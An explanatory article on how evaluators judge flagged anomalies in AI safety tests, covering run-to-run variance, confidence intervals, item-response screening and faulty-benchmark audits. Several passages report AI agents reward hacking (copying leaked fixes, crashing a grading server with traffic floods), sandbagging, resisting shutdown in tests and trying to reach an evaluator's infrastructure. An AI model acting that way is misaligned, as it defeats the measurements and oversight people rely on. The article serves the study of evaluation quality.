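# Expert adjudication of flagged anomalies in AI safety evaluation results

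## What a flagged anomaly is and what could explain it

Expert adjudication of flagged anomalies is the process of deciding what a strange result in an AI safety evaluation means. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, or tends to do something it should not, such as disabling the software that monitors it. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. Sometimes a result looks wrong, for example because the score is far higher than anyone predicted or because the model succeeded in a way the rules forbade. Someone then has to decide whether the model really behaved that way, whether the result was due to chance, or whether the test was faulty.

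Many evaluations test agents, which are systems that do a job through a series of actions. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools (such as a command line) and the loop that passes the result of each action back to the model. They give the agent a task with defined conditions for success, and each attempt at the task is a run. A transcript is the record of a run, including its instructions, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. When the run ends, a grader scores it. The grader may be a set of software tests, a matching rule, a person or another language model. Terms vary; for instance, the AI developer Anthropic calls a run a "trial".

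People use evaluation scores to decide whether to deploy a model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind these decisions as a chain of inferences, from score to capability, and from capability to usefulness and safety in the real world. Any of these inferences can be wrong. For example, an agent may pass a bug-fixing task because it understood the bug or because it copied the patch from the project's version history, and the recorded result is "pass" in both cases.

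In a hypothetical evaluation task, a model must find and repair a fault that makes a program lose records. A skilled engineer would need about four hours, but the model passes in three minutes.

The speed alone proves little, because the four hours are how long the task takes a person, and a model can write in seconds what takes a person an hour to type. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also measures tasks in human time for its "time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the time horizon does not measure how long a model runs continuously. The evaluators in the invented case have a better reason to be surprised, because earlier models worked on this task for forty minutes and nearly always failed.

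### An anomaly needs an expectation

An anomaly is a result that departs from an expectation the evaluators can state. Suppose a new model passes a task estimated to take four hours. If earlier models had all solved the task in five minutes, the team would have more reason to doubt the estimate than the new model's pass.

Expectations can come from earlier models, as here, or from the difficulty of the tasks. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other evaluators, suggests looking more closely at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Expectations can also come from other benchmarks and long-term trends. When METR (2026) could not get a robust measurement of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead used the general trend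 in AI capabilities and scores that OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks. Based on these, METR believed that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Surprising failures also count as anomalies. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable models did relatively worse. They followed these leads, checked by hand, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average rate at which agents solved a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

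A team that reviews only surprising scores will miss faulty scores that match its expectations, so the errors that remain will tend to agree with what the team already believed.

A flag marks a run, a task or a score for review and is not yet a finding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses language models to score transcripts against a list of known kinds of cheating, and lets the models add an "unintended solution" flag to a score. In adjudication, people with the authority to change how a flagged result counts then make a reasoned decision about what it shows.

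Evaluators have no common standard for adjudicating flagged anomalies, and they tend to publish this work under other names, such as "transcript review" or "log analysis". CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of agents from its scope (NAAIMES, 2026).

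### Skill, luck or access to the answer

The model in the invented case may have identified the fault in the program immediately. If so, the pass is genuine model behaviour, meaning that it comes from the model and would recur under the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. For example, the model would succeed again on another program with a similar fault.

The model may instead have guessed. Model outputs differ from run to run, and a hasty patch sometimes passes the tests. That would be natural variation, meaning a difference between repeated measurements when nothing of interest has changed.

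An agent asked to repair a program may pass because a repaired copy was in a folder it could open. The pass would then be a measurement artefact, a result that comes from the task, the scaffold, the infrastructure or the grader rather than from the property the team set out to measure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort such cases from CAISI's records into two groups. In "solution contamination", the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the scoring. On an internal benchmark that asks agents to exploit a particular software vulnerability, some agents instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack, and the grader accepted the crash. At least 4.8% of the transcripts on that benchmark contained a success of this kind, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for the cheating that CAISI found on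 two public benchmarks.

Artefacts can also push a score down. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation where installing missing software packages alone raised performance by 10%. Anthropic describes a run that "failed" the evaluation as written, even though the model had found a better solution for the user.

Whether something is an artefact depends on what the evaluators claim to measure. Suppose a limit on text length cuts an agent off halfway through a task. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the limit distorts the score if the benchmark is supposed to measure a general skill at cyberattacks. If the benchmark is supposed to measure how this model performs with this scaffold and budget, the score is accurate but may not hold under other conditions.

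More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, an agent might have access to a folder containing the repaired program in every run but open it in only one run in ten. The anomaly would then result from both the exposed answer and chance variation between runs. Repeating the task is not enough to settle such a case. Measurement theory separates reliability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from construct validity, which is agreement with what the measure is meant to capture; *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies this distinction to graders. An agent that opens the folder every time will get a perfectly reliable score that does not measure its debugging ability.

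An artefact can bring out genuine behaviour. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber evaluation that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and it set off a security alert after writing and running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. A failing score on that task would not measure the model's skill, but the attempt to reach the infrastructure is still evidence of how the model might behave in real use, since users also give models tasks that turn out to be impossible.

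### What a model can do and what it tends to do

That case splits in two because it covers two questions, one about capabilities and one about propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capability they take a standard formula from educational testing:

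P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. More ability never lowers that chance, which is one half when θ = b. A team might use the formula to state what it expects. If a = 1 and the model's ability is three units below the task's difficulty, the chance of a pass is about 5%, so luck would be enough to explain one pass in twenty runs.

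A propensity works differently, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the model does well, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payout, at $15. A model that takes too much risk chooses the 1% chance of $500, and one that takes too little chooses the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the average payouts.

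They also warn that propensity tests often measure capability as well when the test situations vary in difficulty. In the invented case, a model that never copies the repaired program may be following the rules, or may have failed to find the folder. Kirgis and colleagues list a run in which OpenAI's model o3 tried to find a leaked solution and failed. The score doesn't reflect that attempt, even though it is relevant to the model's tendencies.

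So the three-minute run has no single correct label:

| What happened in the three minutes | Can the model do four-hour debugging tasks? | Does the model keep to its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised the fault and repaired it | Genuine success | No sign of a problem |
| It guessed, and the patch happened to pass | Natural variation | No sign of a problem, though perhaps a habit of submitting unchecked work |
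| It copied the repaired program against an explicit rule | Artefact | Genuine behaviour, if it recurs |
| It copied the repaired program and no rule forbade it | Artefact | Open to argument |

The last two rows describe reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the task or the grader instead of doing the task as intended. The model's state of mind is irrelevant to the capability question. NIST holds that breaching the evaluator's intent damages the measurement whatever the model understood, and treats willingness to break the spirit of an instruction as a separate issue. The wording of the rule matters a good deal for the propensity question, as METR believes that prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

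Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do in practice, and that a core question is whether a success would survive a small change in the set-up. Some would instead count any success, because an agent that finds an unforeseen shortcut has shown ability and evaluators should not dictate its route. Kirgis and colleagues seem right about the skill under test, but they also grant that such successes show some capability, possibly an important one. That concession matters a lot in a security evaluation, because a model that breaks into the grading server has not demonstrated the skill being tested but has demonstrated one that the evaluators may care about more.

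Low scores can also be ambiguous. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, has the competence but withholds the performance. Its low score is an artefact if the question is what the model can do, but the withholding is genuine behaviour if the question is what it tends to do.

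Propensity results can be artefacts as well. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a UK AISI study, gives the example of a model that resists shutdown during a test. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a scenario so contrived that similar effort could have produced almost any behaviour. This concern applies to the study itself, because its first environments typically produced no unsanctioned acts and had to be reworked until some appeared. To address it, the study's team varied 12 features of the scenario randomly and independently, including whether the model was under threat, and used regression to estimate how much each one changed the odds of an unsanctioned act. Across 23 models and 11 environments, some of the largest effects came from plain instructions, including whether the prompt gave the model a goal and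 whether it encouraged the model to act independently. A claim about what a model tends to do should therefore state those conditions.

### The flag threshold and the risk threshold

Evaluators use "threshold" in two unrelated senses. The flag threshold is the score or rule a team uses to decide which results to review, such as "any pass in under a tenth of the usual time". The risk threshold is the level of capability or behaviour at which a safety framework requires action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. It can concern either capabilities or propensities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers should examine both under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.

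Crossing a flag threshold doesn't imply crossing a risk threshold, or vice versa. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold, but still judged the model to be below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model could also improve in line with the trend and cross a risk threshold without producing any anomalous runs. A flag threshold set too low wastes reviewers' time, while a mistake about a risk threshold can put a dangerous model into use or hold back a safe one.

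### From screening to the report

A contested result goes through five stages: screen, flag, diagnose, judge, and report. In the invented case, the team screens its runs with summary statistics and with scanners, which are programs or language models that search transcripts for a defined pattern. Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step pipeline for this. The three-minute pass is flagged because it breaks the rule about unusually short runs.

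Diagnosing an anomaly starts with reading the transcript. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, but CAISI had too many to read every one. In this case, a reviewer finds the point at which the agent opened the folder, removes the repaired program and runs the task ten more times. The model passes once, after half an hour of work. The original pass was therefore an artefact, though the model may have a little of the skill. Under the scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a "reasonable" rating on construct validity requires, among other things, that researchers test alternative explanations, as the reviewer did here, and rule them out or address them.

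Reviewers then judge how the run should count. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures. A team could also discard the run or replace it with a clean one. Reviewers who agree on every fact in the transcript can still disagree about how to count it, for instance because they disagree on whether an agent cheats by opening a folder that nobody told it to avoid. An evaluation report should therefore state the counting rule along with the score. METR did so for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

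## Natural variation between runs

In the invented case, the model passed one of ten runs after the reviewer removed the repaired program. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, so this result is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Before evaluators call a result a real change, they need to know how much results vary between runs under the same conditions.

### Where the variation comes from

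A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each one at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In an agent, a small difference in wording can lead to a different command, whose output then affects everything the model does afterwards.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems taken from GitHub. The study ran the full benchmark ten times for each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, a total of 60,000 attempts at individual problems. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

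Repeated runs differ even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. Rounding errors depend on how the inference software batches and divides its calculations, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token ranks first. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model reasoned identically for 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django. In one run it then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

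Lowering the temperature can also change the model's behaviour. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

Scores on single tasks can vary much more between runs than scores on whole benchmarks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one run of an agent earned none of the 28 points available on a task, while another run of the same agent completed the first stage before it stalled.

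Scores also depend on the machines that run the evaluation. While setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's container (the isolated environment the agent works in) as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated short overruns. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the follow-up experiment, in which the same Claude model attempted the same tasks in the same scaffold under six resource settings. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

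| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resource limits to as much as three times the recommended level mostly prevented errors in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than errors fell, because agents could use methods that need more resources. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, without packages.

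The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but they did not measure this. The probable cause is that the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, which can push a run past its time limit. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. These are one company's tests, mostly of its own models, but only the resource limit changed, so the six-point gap is hard to attribute to anything else.

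Grading also adds variation. A language model grader samples its output, so it may score the same transcript differently if it grades it twice, and human graders disagree with one another. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a statistical framework for assessing how reliable model graders are.

### Standard errors, and runs grouped by task

The usual measure of uncertainty in a success rate is its standard error:

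SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of independent runs. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of p. With 50 passes in 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

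The word "independent" matters a lot here. Suppose the 100 runs are ten runs on each of ten tasks, and the model always solves five of the tasks and always fails the other five. The repeats then add nothing, and the evaluators really have ten observations. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for related observations:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

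Each s is the score of one run, s̄ is the average score, and c labels the task. The sum covers every pair of runs on the same task, and a pair adds to the error when both runs are above average or both are below. In the ten-task example, the standard error rises from 5 points to about 16.

On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the simple one. This figure came from different questions about shared passages, although *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question. The same correction works for repeated agent runs, though its size may be quite different.

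When the groups of prompts are unlabelled, Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* identifies them by clustering prompts with similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of text.

Miller also separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks from the uncertainty that comes from individual runs. With n tasks and K runs on each, the variance (the square of the standard error) is:

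Var = (V_task + V_run / K) / n

V_task is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and V_run is the average variance between runs of one task. Running each task more times shrinks only the V_run part of the total variance. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this case, so any further reduction has to come from adding tasks.

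The data from Bjarnason and colleagues fit this. They evaluated DeepSWE-preview ten times in one scaffold on the same 500 tasks. It solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between evaluations. The simple formula gives a larger standard error, 2.1 points, because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A team that treats the spread between repeats as its whole uncertainty will be overconfident about how the model would do on other tasks.

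Evaluators can remove some of the noise from a comparison of two models by giving both the same tasks and averaging the score differences across tasks. By Miller's formula, this pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favors comparisons within items. Small differences can still take many runs to detect. At the median noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, evaluators need about nine full evaluations of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement.

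### Rare acts and acts never seen

The simple formula fails for rare events. If a model commits no harmful act in 100 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators had proved that the act never happens. A better method is to find the highest true rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

If n runs are all clean, meaning none contains a harmful act, the 95% upper limit on the model's rate of harmful acts is roughly 3/n. So 100 clean runs are good evidence against a rate of 10% but poor evidence against a rate of 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would produce 100 clean runs about 37% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs consist of ten runs on each of ten tasks, and runs on the same task always agree, the limit is about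 26% instead of 3%.

Small counts need similar care. Suppose a new model commits a harmful act in 6 of 50 runs, and the earlier model did so in 2 of 50. The rate seems to have tripled, from 4% to 12%. But if both models were equally likely to commit the act, chance alone would divide the eight harmful acts at least this unevenly between the two sets of runs about 27% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.27).

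The apparent tripling therefore doesn't show whether the rate changed, because the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 6% to 24% for the new model and from about 1% to 13% for the old one. If the true rates were 12% and 4%, the team would need about 200 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence for a change is weaker still if the team picked this comparison out of many because it looked alarming. The six transcripts are still evidence that the new model sometimes commits the act, whatever the old model did.

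### Borrowing strength from similar tasks

Evaluators often can't afford hundreds of runs. Solving a single task in complex agentic settings often costs hundreds of US dollars, according to the AI Security Institute's announcement of HiBayES, a statistical framework for drawing conclusions from small and uneven samples (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*).

The framework arranges evaluation data in levels. Repeats belong to an item, such as one coding problem. Items belong to a subdomain, such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains belong to a domain, such as coding in general. Above these is the AI model that took the tests. An evaluator could estimate every group separately, which is noisy, or average everything together, which hides real differences. HiBayES takes a middle course called partial pooling. Simplified slightly, the model for the number of correct answers in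 domain j is:

Correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = d_j, where d_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Domain j has n_j questions and a success rate of p_j. The logit, log(p / (1 − p)), converts a rate into a number that can take any value. The average logit across domains is μ, and σ describes how much the logits differ between domains. The analysis estimates p_j, μ and σ together. When the domains look alike, σ is small and each domain's estimate moves closer to the average. This shrinkage is strongest for domains with few questions.

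A simplified calculation shows what happens with few runs. Suppose similar tasks have an average success rate m, and the tasks are alike enough for that average to count as much as φ extra runs. After k successes in n runs of a new task, the estimate is:

(φm + k) / (φ + n)

With m = 10% and φ = 10, two passes in two runs give an estimate of 25% instead of 100%, and twenty passes in twenty runs give 70%. In a full analysis, the evaluators would also estimate m and φ from the data.

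Luettgau and colleagues used a fuller version on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, with about ten repeats per task for each model. The models either always passed or always failed most of the 165 tasks. Such tasks have a small V_run in Miller's formula, so further repeats would add little. A plain binomial model also fits these results badly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution.

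The method is Bayesian, so the analyst states a prior (a range of plausible values before seeing the data) and the data update it. With few runs, the prior can strongly affect the result. The first worked example uses a prior under which domains differ by only a few points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but ten per domain probably would not have been. Luettgau and colleagues respond to this sort of criticism that analysts state their priors openly, so others can challenge them. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the data. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* follows a more cautious rule and reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

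Shrinkage is useful when a flagged result is a lucky streak, but it can make a real exception look ordinary. If a model has an unusual skill on one task, its estimate for that task will stay too close to the neighbouring estimates until there are enough runs. Reviewers should look at the raw counts as well.

Under one rule in the HiBayES paper, two AI models count as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Adjudicators should also be wary of this rule, because after two runs an interval may be so wide that it contains almost any other. An interval for the difference between the models is safer.

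### When more runs help

If reviewers disagree about whether a pass was lucky, repeating the task will usually settle the disagreement. More runs under the same conditions narrow the range of plausible pass rates, and the team can calculate in advance how many runs it needs.

Repeating an evaluation can't remove an error that is present in every run. OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Rerunning those tasks would shrink the error bars without correcting the scores. Missing tasks cause a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini. If the other 23 were harder than average, every repeat on the 477 would overstate the score.

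Infrastructure can cause both temporary and persistent differences between results. Heavy traffic comes and goes, so Anthropic suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days to average out its effects. A memory limit stays the same, so two teams with different limits could each get very consistent results and still disagree. To settle the disagreement, one team has to change its limit and rerun the tasks.

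### A trial too small for its question

The same problems arise in tests of how AI affects people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

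Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large drop in success and more than a doubling. They therefore don't show that the models gave no help. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

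The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people finished than they expected, and at the observed rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Four successes in 77 put the true success rate with models below about 13%, which rules out the planned 40.4%. However, the planned ratio between the two rates, about 2.1, is still inside the interval.

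A different analysis gives some evidence that the language models do help. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without them (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).

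This is some evidence of a modest benefit, but it doesn't establish one. The interval for the pooled estimate includes 1, the value for no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis after the main test had come out inconclusive. The estimate also measures success on a typical task rather than completion of the whole core sequence. The stronger cell-culture result leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, so randomisation no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

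The trial therefore does not establish whether there was uplift. At the observed success rate, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. A larger trial of the same design would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it would still test novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

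## Statistical screening for results that need review

Error bars show how much of a score chance could explain, but they don't identify which transcripts need review, and a team can't read them all. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that evaluation runs can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Teams therefore screen their results, starting with the checks that take the least work. They look at figures the evaluation software has already recorded, then compare tasks across models, and finally search the transcripts.

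### Counts and error codes

Dubois and colleagues recommend counting things like messages, tokens and passes for every transcript and looking at the outliers. A program can also count standard error messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied". They suggest reviewing suspiciously short passes and tasks whose scores vary a lot between attempts. They also suggest reviewing runs that stopped close to a message limit, since the tools or the task design may be at fault.

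A count, such as the number of messages in a run, is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Twenty messages may be plenty for a task that needs one command, but a passing run with twenty messages looks odd if every other passing run on that task took two hundred.

The capability formula from the first section gives a rough idea of how unlikely it is for a model to pass a hard task and fail an easy one. With a = 1, a model has a 5% chance of passing a task three units above its capability and a 5% chance of failing one three units below it. It would do both on a given pair of tasks about 0.2% of the time. But if the benchmark has twenty such hard tasks, the model has a 62% chance of passing at least one. The difficulty estimates may also be wrong, especially if they are based on how long the tasks take people.

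These checks find only problems that affect the measured numbers. An agent that copies the answer and then spends an hour running unnecessary tests will have a normal run length. Error counts can also flag runs that have no problem, because some errors are part of the task. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, deliberately leaves Python packages uninstalled, so dealing with missing-package errors is part of the test.

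### Comparing a task with the rest of the benchmark

Exam designers call a question an item, and an item's discrimination is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The invented scores below show how often four models passed three tasks in ten runs each.

| Model | Score on the whole benchmark | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 3 | 0 | 7 |
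| Model 3 | 60% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Model 4 | 80% | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Correlation with the whole score | | +1.0 | undefined | −1.0 |

Task A discriminates well, because stronger models pass it more often. No model passes task B, so its scores don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. The task may be very hard, or it may be broken. Stronger models pass task C less often, perhaps because its answer key contains a mistake that weak models also tend to make, or because the grader penalizes careful work.

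Fitting the formula P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)) to task C would give a negative value for the discrimination, a. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this formula to the responses of a panel of existing models to find suspect questions. For tasks like B, it cites earlier work that added an upper limit on the success rate to the formula and filtered out tasks where that limit was very low.

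Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, work out why a negative correlation is suspicious. Evaluators commonly sum up a model by its total score. If the total captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, then every task must follow the Rasch model, P(success) = σ(θ − z), where z is the task's difficulty and a is the same for all tasks. More ability then means a better chance on every task, so models that pass one task tend to pass the others. If X_j is the result on task j (1 or 0) and S is the total score:

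Cov(X_j, S) = Var(X_j) + Σ_(k≠j) Cov(X_j, X_k)

A task's covariance with the total score is the task's own variance plus its covariances with the other tasks. Under the Rasch model, none of these terms is negative, and the variance is above zero unless every model gets the same result on the task. The task should therefore correlate positively with the total. If the correlation is negative, chance may explain it when there are few models. Otherwise, either the task is faulty or the total score leaves out something the task measures.

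Truong and colleagues tested three statistics based on this reasoning: a task's correlation with the total, its average correlation with the other tasks, and a "scalability" coefficient that compares its links to other tasks with what chance would produce. For each of nine benchmarks, expert reviewers then read the 50 questions with the most suspicious average correlations. The paper's headline precision of "up to 84%" is the highest result among the nine benchmarks, not the average, and reflects 42 faulty questions out of 50.

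The three statistics were also compared on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions invalid. All three beat simpler methods, but they caught different faulty questions and none caught them all. On one question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

In a more worrying case from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, a prompt in Australian slang asked for a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company. The prompt tested whether models would write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that failed to recognize the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

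The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but it needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and few agent evaluations cover that many.

A sound question can also produce a negative correlation. Truong and colleagues show that this can happen when a benchmark measures several skills at once, and *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) models systematic differences in which questions favour which models. This matters for safety evaluations because a weak model with one narrow, dangerous skill would also look like a bad fit. Item statistics can also mislead if most tasks share the same fault, because the faulty tasks will correlate with one another and the sound ones will look suspicious.

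Truong and colleagues tried using OpenAI's o1 for the first round of review on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 of which were invalid, nearly all because of grading problems. Its precision was an impressive 98%, but leading models already answer almost every GSM8K question correctly. A judge that can solve the problems itself is well placed to notice a wrong answer key, but evaluators can't count on having such a judge for the hardest tasks. Precision also doesn't account for faulty questions that the judge approved.

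### How the τ-Bench Airline study found its faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues had only 13 models for their study of τ-Bench Airline, so they used cruder patterns. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written airline policy. The usual measure is pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in five attempts out of five. For a task with c passes in n runs, the estimate is:

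pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

Here C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. The measure is strict, so an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt scores only 59%. If a task's grading rejects correct work even occasionally, it will therefore lower an agent's score a lot.

The team looked for near-universal failure (a success rate below 5%), which resembles task B in the table, and for worse results from stronger agents, which resembles task C. An answer key that contradicts the policy can make stronger agents score worse because they are more likely to follow the policy. In several tasks, for instance, the key required the agent to cancel a booking against the policy.

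With these leads, the team wrote a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and worked through five steps:

1. If the run passed, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the policy, stop.
3. If the agent ignored the customer's main requests, stop.
4. Look for a fault in the task: an answer key that conflicts with the policy or the database, or instructions with several reasonable readings.
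5. Blame the benchmark only if such a fault best explains the failure.

The paper's main text describes the judges as working without the result of the run, which is hard to square with step 1.

The team confirmed by hand that 25 of 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. One database listed the wrong name for a passenger, and a cabin-upgrade tool changed the price but not the cabin.

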